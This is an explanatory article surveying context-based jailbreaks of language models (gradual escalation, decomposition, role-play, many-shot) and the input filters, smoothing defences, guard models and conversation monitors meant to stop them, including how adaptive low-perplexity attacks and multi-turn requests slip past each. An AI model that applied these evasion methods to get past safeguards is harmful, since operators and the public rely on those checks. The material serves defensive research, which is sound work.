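# Defences against context-based jailbreaks: input filters, conversation monitors and their limits

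## What is a context-based jailbreak, and where can a defence stand?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one as a chat assistant, exchanging messages with it. Developers train these assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for weapon instructions or working malware. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to produce such material anyway. A context-based jailbreak relies on what surrounds the request, which may be the earlier conversation, a fictional frame or a very long prompt. Often no single message in it looks harmful, so the simplest defence, a filter that reads one message at a time, can miss it.

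Context matters because a chat model generates each answer as a likely continuation of the whole conversation so far, including its own replies. The software feeds it this text anew each time, so every turn changes the input for the next answer. The model has no separate record of what it has agreed to or refused. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *THRD*, a proposal for a multi-turn defence, that the model's own replies can gradually weaken its resistance to harmful requests, even though no turn is openly malicious.

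Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, found that adding one harmless exchange could move a model from probable refusal to near-certain consent. They gave Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, a sequence of three mild messages that ends in a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured the probability that its answer would begin with a word of consent rather than a refusal. The second message had a 36.2% chance of consent when sent alone and a 99.99% chance after the first message and its answer. For the third message, including the first exchange raised the chance from 17.3% to 99.9%. With the same history, the chance fell below 1% when the third message named the swear word outright instead of referring to the model's own earlier text. The task is trivial, the model is old, and the first word of an answer is only a proxy for the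 whole answer.

A later experiment examined a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, which researchers can read as a rough record of how the model represents that text. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the activations of harmless and harmful single exchanges. It was right more than 99% of the time on new single exchanges. They then took the final answers of five successful multi-turn jailbreaks against Llama 3 8B and varied how much of the earlier conversation came before each answer. The more turns they included, the smaller the share of the answer that the classifier marked as harmful, even though the answer's wording stayed the same. In most cases the share dropped sharply with just one earlier exchange. Presenting the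 history as one long user message instead of a real dialogue made almost no difference. Five conversations on one small model and a hardened version of it are thin evidence about models in general, but the result points in the same direction as the 2024 measurement.

### The main types

In a gradual escalation attack, which Russinovich and his colleagues at Microsoft named Crescendo, the user opens with a general question near the forbidden subject and then asks for a little more each time, usually by referring to something the model has just written. The researchers compare it to the foot-in-the-door sales technique, where a small first agreement makes a larger one more likely. Microsoft wrote on its security blog that the attack usually needs fewer than ten turns.

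A decomposition attack splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines it as a set of sub-requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together are enough to accomplish a harmful goal *h*, though no single one is. In the collection of attacks the benchmark builds on, *k* runs from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. The requests need not grow bolder. The attacker can also scatter unrelated harmless requests among them, as one part of the benchmark does, so that the harmful steps are no longer consecutive. An escalating conversation ends with an answer that contains the forbidden material. The main difference for a defender is that the product of a decomposition may never appear in any one answer, because the attacker can put the pieces together elsewhere.

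In role-play framing, the user asks the model to answer as someone to whom the rules supposedly do not apply. Kumari's *Explained*, an article in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, lists the usual roles as a fictional character, a researcher and a cybersecurity expert. One message can be enough, but the user can also set up the role at the start of a longer conversation, where it can affect everything that follows.

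The remaining type fills a very long prompt with examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes prompts that contain up to 256 invented dialogues in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. The model still refuses after a handful of dialogues, but beyond a certain number it becomes increasingly likely to comply. Anthropic attributes this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training, because success on harmless tasks rises with the number of examples along the same kind of curve. The attack became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens (word pieces) at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models.

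Many filters were built for a different problem. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) presented an automatic search for a suffix, a string of characters that makes a model comply when placed after an openly harmful request. One suffix could work for many requests and on other models. A defender could look for the harmful request itself or for the suffix, which was usually gibberish, as *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) observes. Gibberish has high perplexity, meaning that a reference language model assigns it a very low probability, and a filter can measure that. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of attacks hidden in retrieved emails, reports that such a filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable attacks.

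Escalation, decomposition and role-play attacks use ordinary prose, so the text doesn't look unusual. Escalation and decomposition usually also avoid an openly harmful request. Many-shot attacks are easier to detect by checking the whole prompt, because it is very long and full of harmful questions. In one test, classifying and modifying the prompt before the model received it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

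### Where a check can sit

Pramod and colleagues separate two layers of defence: the model's own safety training, which teaches it to refuse, and an external monitor, which reads the traffic and can block it. The two layers do not always fail together. When Anthropic trained a model to refuse many-shot prompts, the attack still worked but needed more examples. Filters and monitors belong to the external layer and differ mainly in what they read and when.

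In a hypothetical four-turn conversation, a user first asks how banks word their warnings about suspicious logins. The user then asks what makes customers take such a warning seriously, and next requests a sample warning for a staff training course. Finally, the user asks the model to make the sample shorter and more urgent. The result might be good teaching material, but it might also be a phishing email, a fraudulent message that lures people into giving up their passwords.

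An input filter that reads only the newest message might get, for example, a request to shorten something, with no access to what that something is. Microsoft ran into this problem with Crescendo, where no individual prompt was a threat on its own and looking for keywords did not help. Ma and colleagues tested their own detector against two automated multi-turn attacks and found that over 70% of attacks became detectable only at the second turn or later. Checking the newest message is still useful against openly harmful requests, since it takes little compute and happens before the model has written anything.

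A check that reads the full history can connect the fourth message to what it refers to, a bank's warning about a login. A conversation monitor is a system that scores the accumulated conversation and can stop it. Microsoft states that passing the longer context to its existing detectors, without improving them, significantly reduced the success of Crescendo, though it gives no figure. Monitors can read different parts of the history. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) tested a detector that reads only the user's messages, before each answer exists. They chose this so that it could act before any harmful text appeared, and accepted that it would miss evidence found only in the answers. Pramod and colleagues describe every monitor by three such choices: its view (which part of the conversation it reads), its cadence (at which messages it gives a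 score) and its scoring rule. In the bank example, no choice of view can establish whether the user is a trainer or a fraudster, because both could type the same four messages.

The draft answer is the next place for a check. A check here can examine the finished text, such as an email, whatever route led to it. A classifier can read the draft alone or, as an exchange classifier, together with the input that produced it. In the hand-run Crescendo tests of Russinovich and colleagues, an output filter on Google's Gemini Pro chat service intervened on two of ten tasks after the model had complied. Checking answers works less well against a decomposition attack, because each answer may be harmless on its own. Sheta and Masoudi also note that when a model can call tools, a response may trigger an irreversible step, such as a call to an outside service or a change to a file, before any check on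 responses runs.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations as the model runs. It needs little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that on a fixed set of recorded jailbreaks, probes came close to small external classifiers while adding negligible compute. The two also seemed to pick up different signals, so combining them improved detection. The paper's probes were trained not to flag the opening of a text when only later context makes it harmful. Installing a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a business that rents the model over the internet doesn't have. The conversation history also affects the activations. The classifier of Bullwinkel and colleagues, trained on single exchanges, rated jailbroken answers as mostly harmless when the preceding conversation was included.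 Circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model's activations on harmful content, held new single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8% but let through 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks.

Only the user's account provides information from outside the text. In a 2026 description of the cybersecurity safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases of activities such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) differ in who does the work and under what authorisation. If the bank example came from a verified training firm's account, that would count for more than another reading of the email. Account records can also connect conversations. If a user spread the four requests across four chats, a monitor that checks each chat separately would have only one mild message to assess in each. But an account is weak evidence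 about any particular request, and someone else can get hold of a verified user's password.

### How tests score a defence

Most detectors produce a score and flag anything that scores above a threshold the operator picks. In a hypothetical example, a test contains 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless conversations, and the operator tries two thresholds.

| | Attacks (100 in all) | Harmless conversations (1,000 in all) |
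|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the higher threshold | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged at the lower threshold | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 80% at the higher threshold and 90% at the lower. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 4% and 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are real attacks. At the higher threshold that is 80 out of 120 flags, or 67%; at the lower it is 90 out of 190, or 47%. Precision falls when attacks become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

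The attack success rate measures the whole system. It is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden content. At the higher threshold, the detector misses 20 of 100 attacks. If the model refuses 5 of those, 15 succeed, and the attack success rate is 15%. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), therefore reports separately how many attempts get past the guardrail and how many end in harmful output.

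Published success rates need careful reading because researchers count successes differently. The automated version of Crescendo made ten attempts at each of 50 harmful tasks against GPT-4. On average, 56.2% of attempts succeeded, but 98% of tasks had at least one success. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry. Sheta and Masoudi report 149 successes in 200 automated Crescendo runs, or 74.5%, but the other 51 runs stopped because the attacking model's prompt had grown too long, not because the target had resisted to the end. Another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found such judges unreliable enough that they carried out their five attacks by hand.

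A detector's recall means little without its false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors by their recall at a false-positive rate below 10%, reasoning that an operator can tolerate blocking only a small share of harmless traffic. Setting this limit is a decision about risk. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and says it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

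A threshold that works in testing may also fail in real use. Sheta and Masoudi first tuned their detector's threshold on harmless conversations written by another language model, and the detector separated these from attacks almost perfectly. At the same threshold, it flagged more than 90% of the harmless conversations in a sample of real chatbot logs. The machine-written conversations were short, polished chats about subjects like cooking and travel.

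## Can a filter recognise an attack by how the text looks?

The input filters that need the least compute measure only how likely a message's wording is, regardless of its meaning. Researchers first tried them in 2023 against machine-generated gibberish suffixes.

### How perplexity is calculated

A language model assigns every token in a text a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, perplexity is

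PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all *t* tokens. To get it, one takes the natural logarithm of each token's probability, averages the results, reverses the sign and exponentiates. The quantity −log *p* measures how surprising a token is, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 5% comes to about 3 nats, and a token with a probability of 1 in 8,100 comes to 9. A perplexity of 67 means that the text was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 67 equally likely tokens.

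In a made-up example, a prompt has 40 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, followed by a ten-token suffix at 9 nats each. The average is 210/50 = 4.2 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of exp(4.2), or about 67. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 lets this prompt through. That threshold corresponds to an average of 6.9 nats, so with these values the suffix would have to make up about two thirds of the prompt to trigger the filter.

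A windowed filter avoids this by calculating perplexity over short stretches, such as ten tokens at a time, and flagging the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. The suffix alone averages 9 nats per token, a perplexity of about 8,100, so the filter flags the prompt. But short windows also lead the filter to flag harmless text. A ten-token line of code that averages 7.5 nats per token has a perplexity of about 1,800, which is enough for the filter to flag the message even if the rest is plain English.

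A single typing error can push a harmless sentence over a filter's perplexity threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives examples scored with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045. The extra letter raised the perplexity almost eightfold, far more than reversing the sentence's meaning did. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models are not comparable, so an operator who changes the reference model has to set the threshold again.

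### The first tests

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran the published suffix search on 67 harmful goals and obtained 1,407 attack prompts. They added 79 human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections that included chat messages, reading passages, reasoning problems and programming queries. They used GPT-2 to compute the perplexities.

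Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. The best single threshold, 997, reached an F2 score of 87.2%. F2 combines recall and precision, giving recall more weight.

The researchers then trained a small classifier on two features, perplexity and length in tokens. Length helps because a suffix attack contains a complete request plus the suffix, which makes it fairly long, while many of the harmless prompts with huge perplexities were very short. The F2 score rose to 94.2%. In the test set, the classifier flagged 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones. The human-written jailbreaks had perplexities in the same range as normal text, and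 the researchers said their method did not work on them.

Some user messages in the chat collection that Alon and Kamfonas used were a single word, such as "continue", "more" or "yes", and the calculation returned no value for them. They noted that such messages make little sense alone but are meaningful after the earlier turns.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Neel Jain and his colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so that the filter would react to a suffix but never to the request itself. With five small open models, the whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of suffix attacks, and a filter with a ten-token window let through none.

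Jain and colleagues also ran both filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of tasks for comparing chat models. On average, the whole-prompt filter blocked 6.3% of them and the windowed filter blocked 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% when ChatGLM calculated the perplexity to 16% when Guanaco did. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to block roughly one harmless query in ten, and suggested that an operator could pass flagged prompts on to another defence instead of refusing them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes, however, that a well-built filter may need no extra computation, because a model calculates token probabilities anyway.

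### When the attacker knows about the filter

An attacker who expects a perplexity filter can search for a suffix that both works and has low perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this by making low perplexity a second goal of the search. With a modest weight on that goal, almost all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more weight, the attacks succeeded less often than the same harmful requests with no suffix. In the attackers' best configuration, which used a different suffix length, 52% of attacks worked on the model and 32% passed the windowed filter.

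The researchers considered this encouraging for defenders. The search could not satisfy both goals together because text is hard to optimise, since a program can only swap whole tokens and cannot make the tiny adjustments that fool image classifiers. The researchers warned that better search methods might remove this obstacle.

A year later, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, found a weakness that attackers could exploit without a better search method. To avoid the usual argument about which answers count as harmful, they defined an answer as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple", and trained three small open models never to use it. They then put input defences in front of these models and attacked them with full knowledge of the system.

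The perplexity filter stopped every ordinary suffix attack from making the three models produce the word. It stopped 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of the attacks adapted to the filter, depending on the model. Almost all the adapted prompts had a lower perplexity than any of the natural prompts in the comparison. The researchers concluded that no classifier using perplexity or length could have distinguished the adapted prompts from the natural ones.

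In the experiment, the attacker had access to the models' internals, which users of a commercial chatbot lack. The experiment also measured the perplexity of whole prompts, so it does not show how a windowed filter would have performed. Still, the whole-prompt filter failed against adapted attacks in both studies, and the windowed filter that did better in 2023 also blocked harmless instructions more often.

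Perplexity filters have since changed what attackers produce. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks, and many newer search methods build it in. These filters therefore still block the crudest automated attacks, but a role-play scene or a series of mild questions written by hand already has low perplexity and meets the constraint.

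### Defences that alter the prompt

Other input defences change the prompt and check whether the attack still works. The best known is *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which relies on machine-made suffixes being fragile. When the researchers altered 10% of the characters in a suffix, the attack success rate could fall below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the incoming prompt and randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The protected model answers every copy. A separate judge then labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers whose label matches the majority. The method therefore needs *N* answers for every prompt and a judge that can recognise a harmful answer. Robey and colleagues measured a modest loss of quality on ordinary tasks.

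The method comes with a formula for how often it should work. If *α* is the chance that one altered copy no longer jailbreaks the model, the chance that the vote comes out safe is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*ᵗ (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and *α* = 0.8, the result is 99.4%. With *α* = 0.1, it is 0.2%. Voting makes a good chance much better and a poor chance much worse, so everything depends on *α*.

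To calculate *α*, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least *k* of the suffix's characters change. Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, of which 100 form the suffix, and the software alters 20 characters at random in each copy. If five changes are enough to break the suffix, nearly every copy will be safe. Now suppose the 200 characters are a role-play scene that still makes sense until 100 of them have changed. Altering 20 characters can't break the scene, so *α* is zero and the vote gives no protection beyond the model's own refusals.

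The assumption is an idealisation even for suffixes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), a later study that builds on SmoothLLM, states the condition that every suffix that differs from the original in at least *k* places must fail. Robey and colleagues' own measurements showed only that success rates dropped steeply after small changes.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a defence that runs a safety filter on a prompt and on copies of it with some tokens deleted. In its simplest form, it deletes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit *d*, and checks every shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the request alone, so erase-and-check rejects the prompt whenever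 the filter recognises that request as harmful.

This proof holds even for suffixes that nobody has invented yet. The guaranteed detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, so it is easy to find. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter and *d* = 20, the method detected 92% of harmful requests and passed 97% of harmless ones. A smaller classifier trained for the task detected 100% and passed 98%. Because every extra check could raise a false alarm, Kumar and colleagues also trained this classifier on shortened versions of harmless prompts.

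The number of checks rises quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. A suffix of up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks. A block of up to 20 tokens at any position in a 100-token prompt requires around 2,000. If the 20 tokens can be scattered, there are more than 10²⁰ combinations to check, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

The proof also requires the prompt to contain a harmful request that the filter would recognise if it stood alone. In the earlier bank example, deleting words from the end of the last message never uncovers a request for a phishing email, because that message only asks for a shorter, more urgent sample.

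A third approach is to have another language model paraphrase the prompt, in the hope that the new version keeps the request but drops the suffix. The protected model then receives the plain request and can refuse it. Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing cut the suffix attack's success rate from 79% to 5% on the Vicuna model and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco. These reduced rates were close to those for the same requests without a suffix. Paraphrasing does not help when the model would comply with the plain request. On Alpaca, the attack still worked 88% of the time after paraphrasing, because that model complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix.

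Paraphrasing reduced quality on ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%. It was also weak against attackers who knew about it. In the "purple" experiment, it stopped at least 99.6% of ordinary suffix attacks but only 10.2% to 37.5% of attacks adapted to it.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes combining paraphrasing with voting. The prompt is rewritten several times in ways that preserve its meaning, for example by summarising it, and a majority vote is taken over the answers. This is meant to improve on random character changes, which give only moderate protection against attacks written in readable prose and make ordinary answers worse. But a rewrite that preserves the prompt's meaning will also preserve any harmful purpose that is part of that meaning.

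Jain and colleagues also tested a milder change, retokenisation, which keeps the wording but splits it into smaller tokens than usual. It lowered the suffix attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the model's compliance with plain harmful requests, with no attack attached, from 6% to 11%. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to refuse normally tokenised requests and was less reliable on text in an unfamiliar form.

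### An audit with readable attacks

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested these defences against jailbreaks in fluent language. They collected 100 single-message prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts used role play, hypothetical scenarios, rephrasing and similar framings. The researchers tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, running on a local workstation.

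Before looking at the data, they wrote down the assumption each defence relies on, asked whether a readable attack could satisfy it, and predicted what the results would look like if it could not. For erase-and-check, for instance, they predicted that erasing more text would make no difference, and that the shortened versions of any prompt would be either all safe or all unsafe. This is better than explaining a failure afterwards, because the results could have contradicted the explanation.

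As predicted, the average attack success rate against erase-and-check was 13.16% whether it erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and none of the 1,800 records contained both safe and unsafe versions. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for each combination of model and defence. The "self-denoised" method hides 30% of the tokens, has the same model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies.

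| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 |

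No defence lowered the average attack success rate by more than 2.7 percentage points, and in 11 of the 30 pairs of model and defence the attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe. Their main example is Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38%. They suggest that random character changes leave the meaning of a role-play prompt intact but disturb the surface features that the model's refusals depend on. This explanation would fit the 2023 retokenisation result, but they did not test it.

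The 11 increases are weaker evidence than they look. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts when undefended, so in 20 of the 30 pairs a defence could only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. Seven of the increases come from those pairs. On the other two models, the attack success rate fell in six pairs and rose in four.

The perplexity filter never detected anything, yet the success rate rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 and fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4. A separate rule in the software, which compared token ratios, filtered out 803 records. That might explain the fall on Phi-4 but cannot explain the rise on Gemma 4. Some of the differences in the table probably come from chance variation between runs or from the way the software handled the prompts.

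The increase on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM has a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise about 3% of the time if the defence had no effect. The researchers did not adjust for making 30 comparisons, and chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such results among that many. The fall on Granite 4.1 from 56% to 28% under the self-denoised method is an improvement, and it is the change least likely to be due to chance. But the same method coincided with a rise on Phi-4, and 43 of the method's 600 runs ended in errors.

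The 3,000 perplexity records also contain less information than 3,000 different prompts would, because they repeat the same 100 prompts for six models and five thresholds. The filter was a token-ratio version with thresholds from 2 to 10 and a ten-token window. Alon and Kamfonas had used a perplexity threshold near 1,000 and then a classifier that included length, and the audit tested neither. Its result does agree with theirs on the 23 human-written prompts, and the failure of two different filters on readable jailbreaks is stronger evidence than the failure of one.

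The audit's best-supported finding is that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. Without a defence, attacks succeeded between 0% and 56% of the time, depending on the model, a larger difference than any defence made on a single model. That ranking applied only to single-message attacks. When the researchers spread attacks over four turns, some succeeded against models that had refused every single-message attack, and a conversation monitor missed most of the successful attacks.

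The guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled each attack as a success or a failure, and three people checked a subset of its labels. A few wrong labels could create or erase the increases of one or two percentage points on the stronger models. The audit also did not measure how often the single-message defences would have interfered with harmless use. The prompts came from public collections, and nobody had adapted them to any of the defences. An attacker who knew which defence was running could choose among these prompts or write better ones, so the success rates are more likely too low than too high.

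## What does a classifier gain by reading the whole conversation?

Readable attacks get past a filter that measures only how unusual a text is, so a defender needs something that judges meaning. The usual choice is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Guard models mostly judge one prompt or answer at a time. Researchers have tried several ways of giving them, or other classifiers, the whole conversation. Some of these classifiers catch far more multi-turn attacks, but the gain seems to depend at least as much on their training data as on how much of the conversation they read.

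### How a guard model works

An operator gives a guard model a policy and a text, and gets back a label. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a small guard model from the French company Mistral that turns the policy into a yes-or-no question. Its input consists of an instruction that sets how strict to be, a question such as whether the text promotes violence, and the text itself. The model answers with a single token. The software takes the model's raw scores *z* for the tokens "yes" and "no", ignores all other tokens, and calculates

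*s* = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no)))

The value of *s* depends only on the gap between the two scores. If "yes" scores 3 and "no" scores 1, *s* is 0.88. If they score the same, *s* is 0.5, the threshold the researchers used. An *s* of 0.88 does not guarantee that 88% of such texts are harmful, even though it looks like a probability.

The underlying language model can't do this job without training. In one of Mistral's tests, it never flagged anything. The researchers converted public collections of labelled text into the question format and added images and machine-written examples, for a total of about 54.1 million samples. Many of the machine-written examples pair the same text with two questions. A passage that encourages violence gets the answer "yes" when the question is about violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category, so the model has to take the question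 into account rather than just react to an unpleasant text. On a separately designed set of categories, training on public data alone gave an F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, of 61.1%. Adding the machine-written examples raised it to 84.4%.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar process at the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.19 million samples and a fixed policy of nine categories. One category, "jailbreak", applies only to user input. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the team had a model without that training write them. It also paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, to stop the guard model from treating the word "make" as a warning sign.

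Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies vary. To find such texts, the team trained a strict and a lenient version of the classifier and applied the label wherever their labels differed. An operator can choose whether to treat controversial texts as safe or unsafe.

### What current guard models read

The table draws on the comparison by Calvi and colleagues and, for Qwen3Guard, on the Qwen Team's description.

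| Guard model | Developer | Parameters | Reads | Returns | Can the operator rewrite the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6 to 8 billion | Text: the latest prompt or answer, with the dialogue as context | Safe, controversial or unsafe, and a category | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Text and images | A label | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | Text | Written reasoning, then a label | Yes |
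| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Text and images: a prompt, an answer or both together | A score | Yes |

Qwen3Guard comes closest to a conversation-level check because its input can include the earlier dialogue. But it is instructed to judge the newest prompt or answer, and its training labels follow the same format. A streaming version labels each token of an answer as the protected model writes it, so software can stop a harmful answer partway through.

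*Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, from The Decoder, reports average F1 scores on a set of text benchmarks: 84.9% for both Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, 84.0% for Qwen3Guard and 69.1% for Llama Guard 4. These benchmarks grade labels for prompts and answers, so a high score is little evidence that a classifier can detect intent that a user has spread over several messages.

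In the earlier bank example, a guard model that reads only the last message would correctly classify it as safe. Better training on single messages would not change that classification.

In *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two older guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, only the user's prompts from multi-turn attacks. On three test sets, the models flagged between 0% and 2% of the harmful prompts.

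Developers can also train classifiers on conversations that follow chosen patterns. *UniGuard* (2026), which proposes training guard models on several views of the same risk, has a template for such conversations. One pattern is gradual escalation. In another, earlier harmless context makes a later request look less suspicious. In a third, the assistant begins with a warning but later supplies the forbidden details, and a classifier can detect this only if it also reads the assistant's turns.

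### Joining all turns into one input

The simplest way to use the history is to join all the turns and classify the result, but this takes a lot of computation when the conversation is long. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares every token with every other token, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages with 256 tokens each, a total of 6,144 tokens, which require about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the network.

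A monitor that checks the whole conversation after every message rereads the early messages each time. For a conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each, it processes 42,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 4,000. Software can avoid some of this repetition by storing intermediate results or by keeping a running risk score instead of the full text.

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested a classifier that received the full history of medical conversations. Each conversation began by asking GPT-4.1-mini one of 466 questions that a patient might ask a chatbot, in five risk categories that included misdiagnosis and health misinformation. Another language model then played the user and pressed for an unsafe answer over three more turns. A judge model rated every answer on a five-point scale, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The share of unsafe answers rose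 from 34.8% on the first turn to 77.7% on the second and 78.8% on the fourth.

For the defence, GPT-4.1-mini also served as the classifier. It assigned each new message to one of the five risk categories or to a harmless one. If it chose a risk category, the software put a warning naming that category in front of the message sent to the chatbot. The share of unsafe answers on the fourth turn fell from 78.8% to 26.6%, but on the second turn it was still 46.1%.

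The classifier became much worse at identifying the risk category as the conversation grew, with accuracy falling from 95.5% on the first turn to 48.5% on the fourth. But on each turn it labelled only 1% to 7% of the harmful messages as harmless. Most of its mistakes were confusing one risk category with another. In two thirds of those, it chose unlicensed medical practice, because the messages came to resemble requests for a prescription.

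All the conversations in this part of the test were attacks, and the classifier flagged at least 93% of the messages. Adding a fixed warning to every message would have covered almost the same set. The drop in unsafe answers may therefore be due more to the warning than to the classifier's use of the conversation history.

On 100 harmless prompts, the classifier raised 45 false alarms, and a version that used Claude Sonnet raised 16. The prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe requests worded like unsafe ones, so ordinary patients would probably trigger fewer false alarms. Each prompt was a single message, so the test did not measure how often the classifier would flag a long but harmless conversation.

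Sheoran and Hao ran the same attacker against Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any classifier. On the first turn, 31.8% of Claude's answers were unsafe, close to the share for GPT-4.1-mini, but this fell to 4.1% by the fourth turn. Claude explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first answers and 38.8% of its fourth. As the conversation grew, GPT-4.1-mini's refusals weakened while Claude's strengthened, which the researchers tentatively attribute to differences in training. For a classifier too, extra turns can be evidence of an attack or can make a request look more legitimate.

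Many-shot attacks are a special case because the whole attack arrives in one message. The prompt check that nearly eliminated them in Anthropic's 2024 test needed a context window large enough for the prompt, but no stored history. That result is more than two years old, and it doesn't show that the same approach works against an attack spread across mild messages.

### Summarising each turn, then classifying the sequence

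Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler avoid joining the messages into one long input. A small language model first converts each message separately into a list of 768 numbers that summarises it. A second network then receives these summaries in order, each marked with who wrote the message, and outputs a single probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. It also has access to the representations of individual tokens, so it can still use a telling phrase that a summary leaves out.

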